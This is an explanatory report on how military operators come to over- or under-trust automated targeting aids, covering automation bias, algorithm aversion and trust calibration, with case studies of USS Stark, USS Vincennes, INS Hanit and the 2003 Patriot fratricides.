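# Operator training and trust in military AI: soldiers who switched automated systems off and soldiers who over-relied on them

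## How operators come to trust an automated targeting aid too much or too little

An automated targeting aid is a military system that detects, identifies or recommends targets, or engages them under a person's supervision. These aids range from a radar console that marks an aircraft for a closer look to a missile battery that fires unless someone stops it. Many of the newest are decision-support systems. This software, now often built on AI, analyses data and recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. The operator is whoever uses or supervises the aid and can accept, reject or override its output.

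Operators over-rely on a targeting aid when they follow it, or leave it unchecked, more than its accuracy warrants. They under-rely on it when they ignore, override or disable it even though it would have improved their decision. An operator who accepts a false identification may attack their own or allied forces (fratricide), and one who dismisses a true warning may let a missile through. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that researchers had often found both errors. Most concern about military AI focuses on over-reliance. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) acknowledge this in *What is Human in Judgment?* but argue that unwarranted rejection can do just as much harm.

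### From a detection cue to automatic fire

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army, describes how the operator's job changed in air defence. At first, gun crews found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. Later, computers pooled the radar data and recommended which unit should engage which threat. Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system that the Army fielded in the early 1980s, put part of the engagement logic into the weapon itself, because fast and numerous threats left people too little time.

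Identification is the difficult step. The aid has to label each track (its running record of one moving object) as friendly, hostile or unknown. One input is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, or it may be friendly with broken equipment.

Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale, drawn up by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, that ranks automated systems by how much they leave to the operator. At the lowest step, the computer gives no help. Further up, it narrows the options, then suggests one. At step five, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at step six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. At step ten, it ignores the operator.

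Steps five and six correspond to the two firing modes that matter most here. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. So if the operator hesitates or is looking at another screen, the system still fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. Patriot has both modes, and its operator can switch between them during a battle.

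Sheridan calls the resulting job supervisory control. The machine runs the process, and he lists the person's tasks as monitoring it, intervening when needed, learning from experience, changing the computer's instructions, and planning. This is often lighter work than manual control from moment to moment, but Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. The supervisor also needs considerable expertise to recognise whether the system is behaving correctly. Designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, and those remaining tasks may not form a coherent job that a person can keep in mind.

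### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

An aid's advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or reject it. Leaving a track unmarked also counts as advice, because it amounts to a report that nothing is there.

| | Operator follows the aid | Operator rejects the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Correct decision | The operator lets a threat through, or fires on a track the aid had correctly marked friendly |
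| **Aid is wrong** | The operator fires on a friendly track, or misses a threat the aid missed | The operator catches the machine's error |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it did not flag. Skitka, in a report to NASA titled *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an automated directive without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. An operator who fired on an airliner that the console had labelled hostile would be making a commission error, and one who overlooked a low-flying missile because no alarm sounded would be making an omission error.

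Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as a person's, leads to the outcome in the upper right cell. Kahn and colleagues stress that it is distinct from automation bias. An operator without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms and may use the aid well.

The table classifies outcomes, but a bad outcome does not by itself prove that the operator relied on the aid too much or too little. An aid that is right 99 times in 100 will eventually mislead an operator who had good reason to follow it. Lee and See accept in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some of the results will be wrong. To attribute a particular shot to over-reliance, an investigator has to establish how accurate the aid was in those conditions, what else the operator could have checked,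 and whether there was time to check it.

The standard vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers and managers, rather than operators, commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can lead operators into misuse or disuse, so a crew's error may stem from design decisions made years earlier.

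### How trust comes to match or miss reliability

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust encourages, but so do workload, perceived risk and doubts about one's own skill. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to turn it on.

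Calibrated trust matches how reliable the aid is in the situation at hand, so a correct overall impression is not enough. Lee and See also call for resolution, meaning that trust changes in step with capability. If an aid's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% and the operator's confidence barely shifts, resolution is poor. They also call for specificity, meaning that trust varies by function and over time. A well-calibrated operator might trust a system's tracking of ballistic missiles but doubt its identification of aircraft, and might trust both less once an enemy starts jamming. Describing a whole crew as "trusting" or "distrustful" can therefore mislead, because the same people can over-rely on one function of a console and under-rely on another.

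Operators base their trust in an aid on how it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. New operators usually know little about its past performance. They have a briefing, a manual and whatever colleagues say, so their trust may begin as something close to faith and only later rest on experience. Rumour affects that early trust. Lee and See cite a study in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate cancelled the effect.

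An operator's initial trust or distrust then reinforces itself. Operators who distrust an aid leave it off, so they never see it succeed and have no reason to reconsider. Those who trust it check it less often, miss occasional faults and come to trust it more. Small initial differences can therefore lead two similar people to opposite extremes. Operators who expect perfection at first may also abandon an aid once they see it make mistakes.

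The loop is harder to escape with some aids than with others. An operator can ignore a cueing aid, search the screen unaided and still see whether its cues were any good. But to learn how an automatic firing mode behaves, the operator has to turn it on, if only in a simulator.

### One aid, two crews

A hypothetical example shows how easily experience misleads. Suppose an aid flags 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of friendly ones, and suppose the sky holds 1,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one. Among 1,001 such tracks the aid will raise, on average, 0.95 true alerts and 20 false ones. The share of alerts that are true is

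0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 20) ≈ 4.5%.

The aid labels about 98% of all tracks correctly, but about 95% of its alerts are false. Because most tracks are friendly, even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) described the same problem in warning systems generally. When the danger is rare, even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold can give mostly false warnings, and operators often respond to them slowly or not at all. Parasuraman and Riley partly blame designers who set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate, which is how common the danger is.

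The first crew works in that sky for months. It sees about 21 false alerts for every true one and reasonably learns that an alert is usually false. If it then stops looking at alerts, it is under-relying on the aid, because a flagged track has a 4.5% chance of being hostile, about 45 times the 0.1% chance for a track picked at random. The sensible response to an alert is to examine the track more closely. If a second, independent check as good as the aid also indicates that the track is hostile, the chance rises to about 69%.

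The second crew has trained in a simulator where half the tracks are hostile, because an exercise with 1,000 airliners and one attacker would waste too much time. Over ten hostile and ten friendly tracks, the crew can expect nine or ten true alerts and has an 82% chance of seeing no false ones. It therefore probably deploys without ever having seen a false alert. The first alert after deployment is about 95% likely to be false, but the crew's own experience gives it good reason to fire. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied people at this point, when automation first fails after a run of correct performance. They distinguished wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, from missing advice, which exposes complacency.

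The two cases involve the same aid but a different mix of tracks, and that mix can change overnight. If war breaks out and one track in ten is hostile, the same alert is right about 84% of the time, and the scepticism the first crew learned from experience becomes dangerous.

Whether a crew should fire on an alert depends on the harm each error would do as well as on the odds that the track is hostile. When only 4.5% of alerts are for hostile tracks, firing on an alert alone makes sense only if letting a hostile track through would be more than 21 times as bad as shooting down a friendly one. A crew guarding a city against a nuclear missile might accept that ratio, but a crew watching an air corridor full of airliners should not. In the peacetime sky, only about one unflagged track in 20,000 is hostile, so well-calibrated operators there would doubt the aid's alerts but largely trust it when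 it flags nothing.

### What training could change

The second crew did not know how many false alerts to expect in the airspace it was about to defend. Lee and See recommend teaching operators how reliable an aid is likely to be, how it works, what it is meant for, and how circumstances affect its capability. This is probably the cheapest form of training, but there is reason to doubt that it is enough. In a simulated flight task, Skitka told students that their aid could make mistakes and their other instruments could not, yet they still followed its wrong directives about four times out of six.

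Practice with failures teaches crews more, since a crew that has only watched an aid succeed has little idea what failure looks like on the screen. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, wants units to rehearse with AI that is wrong, degraded or under enemy manipulation, much as they practise with map and compass in case GPS fails. Hawley and colleagues point out that instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has discovered. Exercises can therefore teach known weaknesses and a general habit of checking, but not every way an aid can fail.

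Operators also need to be skilled at the task without the aid. An operator who cannot identify an aircraft unaided has no basis for overruling a machine that misidentifies one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in the 1980s that automated plants might be "riding on the skills" of former manual operators, and wondered where their successors would learn those skills. Hawley and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests training people in manual operation first and automated operation afterwards, so that they can compare the two. Operators then need regular simulator sessions to maintain their manual skill. This is expensive, contrary to the hope that automation will cut training costs, because crews have to master both ways of working and get no manual practice during routine automatic operation.

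Training can't solve some of the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Lee and See report that highly experienced pilots, like novices, missed automation failures while handling several tasks at once. A well-trained operator with several other tasks may still miss a bad track, and adding an operator is more likely to help than more training.

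### A crew's error or a commander's order

Training operators' judgement helps only where they have room to use it. If standing procedure requires a crew to approve whatever the software recommends, an operator who approves a wrong target is following instructions. Kahn and colleagues hold that harmful deference to a decision-support system is usually human error, except where procedures written by people direct operators to carry out its recommendations without critical thought. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, such a procedure may be abuse of automation by managers, and sending the operator on a course about automation bias would not address the cause.

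Even when nobody has ordered them to defer to an AI, commanders can feel pressure to do so because it is safer for their careers. In the Modern War Institute article, Hay writes that a commander who trusts personal judgement and errs may look negligent, while one who follows the AI and errs can say they used the most advanced tool available.

Some orders to trust the machine are sound. Lee and See hold that automation should have final authority over some time-critical decisions. In both Gulf wars, Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode, though misclassified tracks also led it to fire on friendly aircraft. Telling a crew to check a track achieves nothing if they don't have time to do it. The people who choose the firing mode, set the identification rules and decide which aircraft may fly nearby then have to make the judgement in advance.

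## Warship crews who silenced, disbelieved or switched off their systems, 1987 to 2006

People who argue that crews distrust and disable automated defences often cite three warships. In 1987 an Iraqi jet crippled the frigate USS Stark, whose close-range defensive gun wasn't ready to fire. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its radar was tracking accurately. In 2006 a missile hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit while its defences were reportedly off. Official investigators reconstructed the two American cases almost minute by minute, and their findings don't fit the distrust explanation well.

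### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

Stark carried Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*, the gun fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile. An Exocet, the anti-ship missile that hit Stark, flies just below the speed of sound and crosses that mile in about five seconds, so the crew must have the gun ready before anyone sees a missile.

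Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the US Navy (2018) released a censored copy of his report under freedom-of-information law. Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. At about 20:15 local time its captain, Glenn Brindel, learned that an Iraqi aircraft was flying south over the water. He told the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the combat information centre, to watch it closely. At about 20:50 the Phalanx operator left his console to go to the toilet. He had a senior technician's permission but didn't tell the tactical action officer, and his position was still empty when the missiles arrived.

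Stark's radar picked up the jet at about 21:01, and an operator tracked it continuously. The watch expected it to fly past and prepared to collect data for a routine report. At 21:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked to send the standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer told him to wait. The jet turned towards Stark at 21:05 and nobody in the centre noticed. The tactical action officer saw the change of course at 21:07, as the pilot was launching his first missile. He sent for the captain, ordered radio warnings and told a colleague to take over the weapons control console, but the ship's second-in-command was sitting there and had to get up first. Two Exocets hit Stark at 21:09 and killed 37 of the crew. The ship had not fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

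The three accounts of the gun's condition differ, but in none of them was it in automatic mode. Sharp found that Phalanx was in stand-by for the entire attack, and that neither the tactical action officer nor the technician beside him had put it even into manual air-defence mode. According to the US Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put it in stand-by at about 21:08. Brindel told reporters that it was in manual mode and that he could not switch it to automatic in time. Sharp's finding deserves the most weight because he had access to the ship, the witnesses and the equipment records. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode, but that objection would not apply if the gun was only in stand-by.

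Phalanx had also intermittently failed one of its operability tests, a fault technicians later traced to a badly connected wire. Brindel knew about the failures but did not file a casualty report (the Navy's notice of defective equipment), because his combat systems officer had told him the gun would still work in an emergency setting and a replacement part was on order. The crew had not fired the gun for practice or calibration since 22 March, eight weeks earlier, and the calibration firing was overdue. Some wrongly believed they could fire it only in areas approved for gunnery.

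After the Navy relieved him of command, Brindel wrote that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. Some equipment had failed, including the air-search radar's automatic tracking. But the operators were following the jet anyway, and a wiring fault does not explain why nobody took the gun out of stand-by. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported Sharp's conclusion that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly.

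Many retellings say the crew had silenced the audible alarm on a different system, the SLQ-32, because it went off too often. The SLQ-32 is a receiver that detects radar signals from aircraft, ships and missiles. No legible finding in Sharp's report records that the crew silenced the alarm, but the Navy blacked out many of the findings about sensors and nearly all of the opinions on the attack, so the report doesn't rule it out.

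Stark's crew knew about the jet's radar lock even if someone had silenced the alarm. The US Naval Institute describes the SLQ-32 operator hearing the radar lock on to the ship for seven to ten seconds at about 21:08. A minute later, an officer was radioing the regional commander that the ship had "been locked-on to twice" when the transmission broke off. A silenced alarm might have made the crew notice the lock some seconds later, but the gun still wasn't ready by the time of that call, when officers knew the jet was targeting them.

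The delay occurred despite intelligence warnings of a possible attack. Briefers had told the ship's officers in February that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Two messages in the days before the attack covered recent Iraqi sorties against shipping, and Brindel attended a briefing on them on 16 May. Sharp found that the tactical action officer gave little or no credence to the possibility that this jet would attack. The officer also thought the ship was at a lower state of readiness than Brindel did.

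Brindel's own account is consistent with a deliberate choice not to use automatic fire. That can be a sensible precaution in waters full of friendly and neutral traffic, but only if an operator is at the console and ready to act. Stark had neither automatic fire nor such an operator. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy reprimanded Brindel and the tactical action officer.

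### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The attack on Stark changed how American captains in the Gulf saw their duty to their crews. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled that commanders afterwards received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Just over a year after the attack, Captain Rogers of USS Vincennes fired on Iran Air Flight 655. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, listed "the Stark incident" among the factors in Rogers's decision. Both accounts appear in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

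Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and weapons. Aegis recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare the data from each moment with what the crew reported.

Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off at 06:47 GMT from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, throwing books and loose equipment onto the floor of the combat information centre. When the airliner's track appeared, the identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late and did not match it. Vincennes shot the airliner down seven minutes after take-off, killing the roughly 290 people on board.

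Identification depended partly on the mode of the aircraft's IFF replies. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Altitude mattered too, because an attacking aircraft might descend towards the ship while an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas would climb.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | Mode III, code 6760; 6,160 feet at 34 nautical miles | Mode II, code 1100, "possible F-14" |
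| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet and climbing at 20 nautical miles | One operator recalled that the altitude had begun to fall |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 nautical miles; 371 knots | Continuous reports of falling altitude; one controller recalled 7,700 feet at 15 nautical miles |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 nautical miles as the first missile left; 385 knots | One operator recalled 7,800 feet at 10 nautical miles; another recalled 445 knots and a descent |

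The tapes contain no Mode II reply from the airliner. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor's separate IFF indicator accepted replies only from a chosen range of distances, which did not move with the track he had selected. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. While its symbol moved towards the ship, the indicator kept receiving replies from around the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far, so a parked aircraft's reply could have reached Vincennes.

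American intelligence associated code 1100 with Iranian F-14 fighters, some of which had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The supervisor announced the code over the internal voice network, and another operator wrongly labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers shared. Those screens could not show altitude in real time, so they did not show that the aircraft was climbing, which would have cast doubt on the label.

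Another, smaller problem with the large display was that it drew the airliner's route as a single line, slightly west of the true centreline, although the air corridor was 20 nautical miles wide. The flight was a little over three nautical miles from the centre, well inside the corridor. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the centreline, so he took the deviation as a sign that this was not an airliner.

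Investigators never fully explained the altitude reports. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, made most of them, and his console readout would have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that he was convinced he was watching an F-14 attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The petty officer may have called out only the falling range, which listeners mistook for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his screen. Some of the testimony was certainly contaminated, since Fogarty traced one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when it was falling into the sea.

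Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his senior air-defence officer for the air picture. The officer passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without looking at the readout on his console, which would have contradicted them. He later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable, and that the data had meant nothing to him at the time.

#### Did the crew overrule a correct identification?

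Kahn and colleagues cite this case as an example of harmful algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The US Department of Defense report does not support that description. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this themselves. Operators could not tell from the radar how large the aircraft was. An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy".

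The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use every IFF mode and follow commercial routes. Aegis gave the crew an accurate course, speed, altitude and code, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was.

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used Aegis as his only source of tactical information. The crew failed to use data that would have improved the decision, which counts as under-reliance even though nobody seems to have distrusted the system. But they also accepted a stray IFF reading from the ship's own electronics and attached it to the wrong aircraft, which is closer to over-reliance. Telling them to trust the equipment more would not have helped them decide which reading to believe.

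The investigators' superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that the reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Without the F-14 label, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft flying towards him from a military airfield and not answering warnings. Crowe may be right that Rogers would have fired anyway, but a steady climb is some evidence against an attack, and Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

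The crew of USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, reached a different conclusion from similar data. At least one operator recalled judging the track to be a civilian flight carrying pilgrims. The captain saw it at about 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat to his ship. His decision was easier because he was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for him. On Vincennes, too, someone stood up and called out that this might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark, and the engagement went on.

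#### What training had covered

Vincennes had the Navy's highest readiness ratings, and Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained except for the anti-air warfare coordinator, who had not completed his qualification. The ship's reorganisation for the Gulf had given much of the coordinator's job to the senior air-defence officer, who also had to relay reports by radio. Crist thought that putting an inexperienced officer in the coordinator's seat had removed a second check on the operators' reports.

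The ship had also sailed at short notice and missed two exercises designed for the Middle East, though one exercise on the way, in the Philippines, did require the crew to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in Oman in the week ending 13 July, but American ships in the Gulf seldom had to deal directly with airliners. Of the 150 warnings they issued to aircraft in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial flights, so a crew could easily come to assume that an aircraft it had to challenge was military.

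Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, to find a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected track, and to review how it trained IFF operators. He also wanted crews to practise telling airliners from attackers, for instance by flying some target drones on airliner routes with civilian codes during live missile exercises. More drills against attacking aircraft alone might have made the crew faster but no better at recognising an airliner.

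### INS Hanit, 14 July 2006

The case of INS Hanit comes closest to the popular picture of a crew switching off its defences, but there is much less public evidence for it than for the American cases. Most of what is publicly known about the Israeli Navy's inquiry comes from press reports, and no public timeline is as detailed as the American ones.

Two days into the 2006 Lebanon war, Hezbollah hit the Israeli warship Hanit off the coast near Beirut with an anti-ship missile, usually described as an Iranian-supplied C-802. It killed four sailors. Hanit carried Barak interceptor missiles and a Phalanx gun, but neither stopped the missile. Press accounts broadly agree that the defences were not set to fire automatically, but are less clear about which systems were off and who made the decision. Some describe a precaution to protect Israeli aircraft nearby. In others, an officer shut down part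 of the system without telling the captain.

If the first version is correct, the crew made a deliberate safety choice, and whether it was sound depends on what they knew. If Hezbollah had no anti-ship missiles, automatic fire would have put friendly aircraft at risk while giving Hanit little protection. The navy reportedly did not expect such a missile, although Israeli newspapers later reported that an intelligence officer had raised the possibility beforehand and that no warning reached the ship. Without a warning, a well-trained crew might have made the same choice.

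The second version points to a failure of command on board, because a captain cannot weigh a risk that nobody has mentioned. Better training might have helped there, if only by making sure officers reported any change in the ship's defences. Either version could be true even if nobody doubted that Barak and Phalanx worked.

### Did untrained operators disable their systems?

The claim that operators turned off or ignored a system because they lacked training combines two separate points, what they did and why. The evidence for each possible cause varies by ship.

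| Possible cause | USS Stark | USS Vincennes | INS Hanit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the system | None recorded | Little sign of it; officers relied on spoken reports | None established |
| Nuisance alarms | Alleged, but not in the legible findings | None recorded | None established |
| Deliberate safety choice | Possible, on the captain's account | No defence was off | Plausible, to protect friendly aircraft |
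| Bad intelligence | No; officers had warnings and discounted this one jet | Warnings of an attack made an F-14 seem likely | Probably important |
| Poor training or preparation | Strong evidence | Contributed, alongside display design and stress | Unclear |

The Stark case partly supports the claim. The crew was badly prepared and left a defensive system unused, but there is no good evidence that anyone disabled it because they doubted it. Practice at readying the gun, and a rule against leaving its console without a relief, would have addressed the recorded failures more directly than a lesson about trusting automation.

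The Hanit incident may support the first half of the claim, that crews switch defences off. It doesn't yet support the second half, because the reported reasons were the presence of friendly aircraft and the navy not expecting the missile. The Vincennes incident is cited for the claim but supports neither half, because the crew left Aegis running throughout and most of the watch was qualified.

Nuisance alarms may still be harmful, but the experiments on false alarms are better evidence of that than the story of Stark's silenced alarm.

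## Patriot crews and automatic mode, 1984 to 2003

The gun on USS Stark was not ready to fire when the missiles arrived. US Army Patriot batteries had the opposite problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down two friendly aircraft ten days apart and killed three airmen. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley traces both losses to decisions the Army had made years earlier. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and after the war he led the Army's efforts to make its operators more vigilant. He had also warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, which gives him a stake in the story, so the official inquiries are a useful check on his account.

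### How a Patriot battery engages a target

A battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station. Two operators in the station watch a digital map that marks each track with a symbol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Several batteries report to a battalion command post, where an officer called the tactical director coordinates them. The Air Force controls when they may fire.

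An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the computer calculates its altitude, speed and path. The computer uses these to classify the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmissions). It also exchanges identification friend or foe (IFF) signals with friendly aircraft and predicts where a ballistic missile will land. The operators then add what they know from other sources and apply the rules of engagement.

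Patriot operators must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless they stop it. In both modes, they can still abort the interceptor in flight if they realise the mistake within the few seconds before it arrives.

Hawley regards semi-automatic mode as a small step beyond Hawk, the Army's previous system, and automatic mode as a much larger one. An engineer at the main contractor once told him that the company had adapted automatic mode's control logic from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles.

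The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first wave of a Soviet nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to begin, its computer ran most of the battle. That was reasonable because hardly anything friendly flies that high, and hesitating could have let a nuclear warhead through. But Patriot operates in the lower sky, where friendly aircraft also fly and tracks are often ambiguous.

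Hawley took part in development studies before the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984. Some in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal operating mode, but the studies suggested that it was unsuitable against aircraft. The control logic was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or unclear situations. It also gave operators few points at which they could influence one decision and leave the rest to the computer. The first guidance to units was therefore not to use automatic mode. Developers kept the mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

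### What the Army learned from the 1991 Gulf War

From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in 1991 Iraq fired Scuds, which are missiles of this type. Operators have too little time to engage ballistic missiles manually, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley heard stories of near misses in which the system had misclassified friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. The Army came home proud of Patriot, and in his view that pride turned into complacency and then unwarranted trust in automatic mode.

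The evidence for that pride was weaker than it looked. The Army first said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted, according to the Los Angeles Times, and later reduced its claim to 24 destroyed warheads. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, examined video of 28 engagements and found no destroyed warheads. A congressional study put the number of successful intercepts between zero and four. The dispute was still going on in 1999, when Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues reviewed the Army's studies and the MIT analysis in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*.

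According to Postol, the count was inflated because Scuds often landed where they did no damage, and people took the lack of damage as proof of an interception. If he was right, even experienced crews had based their trust on faulty feedback. But commanders could not have judged from a perfect interception record whether automatic mode was safe around aircraft. They also needed to know how often Patriot mistook friendly aircraft for missiles.

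In 1992, while working on an Army project about automated command and control, Hawley concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He urged caution on the people who developed the system and its training, but did not persuade them. He then wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*, the primer that he and two colleagues published in 2005.

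By Hawley's account, the Army instead gave operators less training after the war and staffed crews with less experienced people. Training also became narrower. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported on a briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre, which found that Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". An operator would need these skills to notice that a supposed missile was really an aircraft.

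A technical specialist on the Army's later investigation told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. That is generous, since Hawley himself thinks researchers in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make with automation but not how many or when. The Army also had other warnings. Similar incidents had occurred in operational tests, and military exercises had repeatedly shown that the IFF equipment was unreliable.

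### False missiles before the invasion

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted up to 40 American Patriot batteries in the 2003 war and 22 from four allied countries. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so Patriot endangered aircraft mainly if it misclassified them as missiles.

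Crews knew before the invasion that this could happen. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, describes what he saw as a television reporter with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. Once, the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile appeared on the battalion's screens, and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the symbol appeared when nothing was there. Soldiers said they had never seen such false tracks before Kuwait, and one officer wrote daily reports about them for higher command.

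A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks. According to an internal Army document that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait could not reproduce the tracks in the battery's training system, so crews could not practise telling them from real missiles.

Riggs's evidence gives some reason to doubt that crews trusted Patriot blindly. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. After a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war on 20 March, one of its soldiers said he had at first wondered whether the missile was real. But the rules of engagement did not change, and a battalion could still launch without higher approval.

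### The Tornado, 23 March

Tornado ZG710 was the second of two Royal Air Force jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 02:48 local time, the pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet. Both crew members died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

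The battery's operators were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The Ministry of Defence does not name the firing mode, but it describes the crew deciding to engage, so automatic fire may have played no part in this shootdown.

The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile using very broad criteria, which its designers had based on the many such missiles available around the world. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria once the aircraft began to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and matched to what Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

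Two separate IFF failures left the aircraft unidentified. The Tornado should have answered in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, but there was no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. The inquiry thought the most likely reason was a power failure, which might not trigger a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted form, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry found that the navigator had not turned the IFF off, by accident or on purpose, although early press accounts had suggested that the airmen forgot to switch it on.

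The computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a missile, so an operator who took the missing reply as confirmation of that classification was counting the same evidence twice.

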